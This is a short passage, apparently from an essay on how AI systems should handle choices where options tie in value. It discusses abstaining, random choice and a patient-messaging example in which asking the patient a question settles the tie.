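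Abstaining is less useful when the system must act quickly. Wang points out that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its driver, and considers two alternatives. A system could pick at random, which is fast but seems inappropriate for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. Or it could resolve the choice as people sometimes do, by reconsidering its priorities until it has a preference. Wang thinks current AI can't do this the way humans can, and that letting it revise its own objectives could be dangerous.

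There is usually time in a conversation to ask the patient a question. A and B tie when accuracy has a weight of 0.4, so the most useful question would separate patients who give it more weight from those who give it less. One example is "Would you like the exact survival figures now, even if they are hard to read?" A patient who says yes probably gives accuracy a weight above 0.4, and A scores higher than B at every weight in that range.

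How to use the answer later depends on whether the patient already had a preference. If so, the answer is evidence about what this patient values. If not, the patient may have formed a preference by answering. The answer would still be a good reason to send A, but it would not show that A had been better all along, and a developer should be careful about training on it as if it did.
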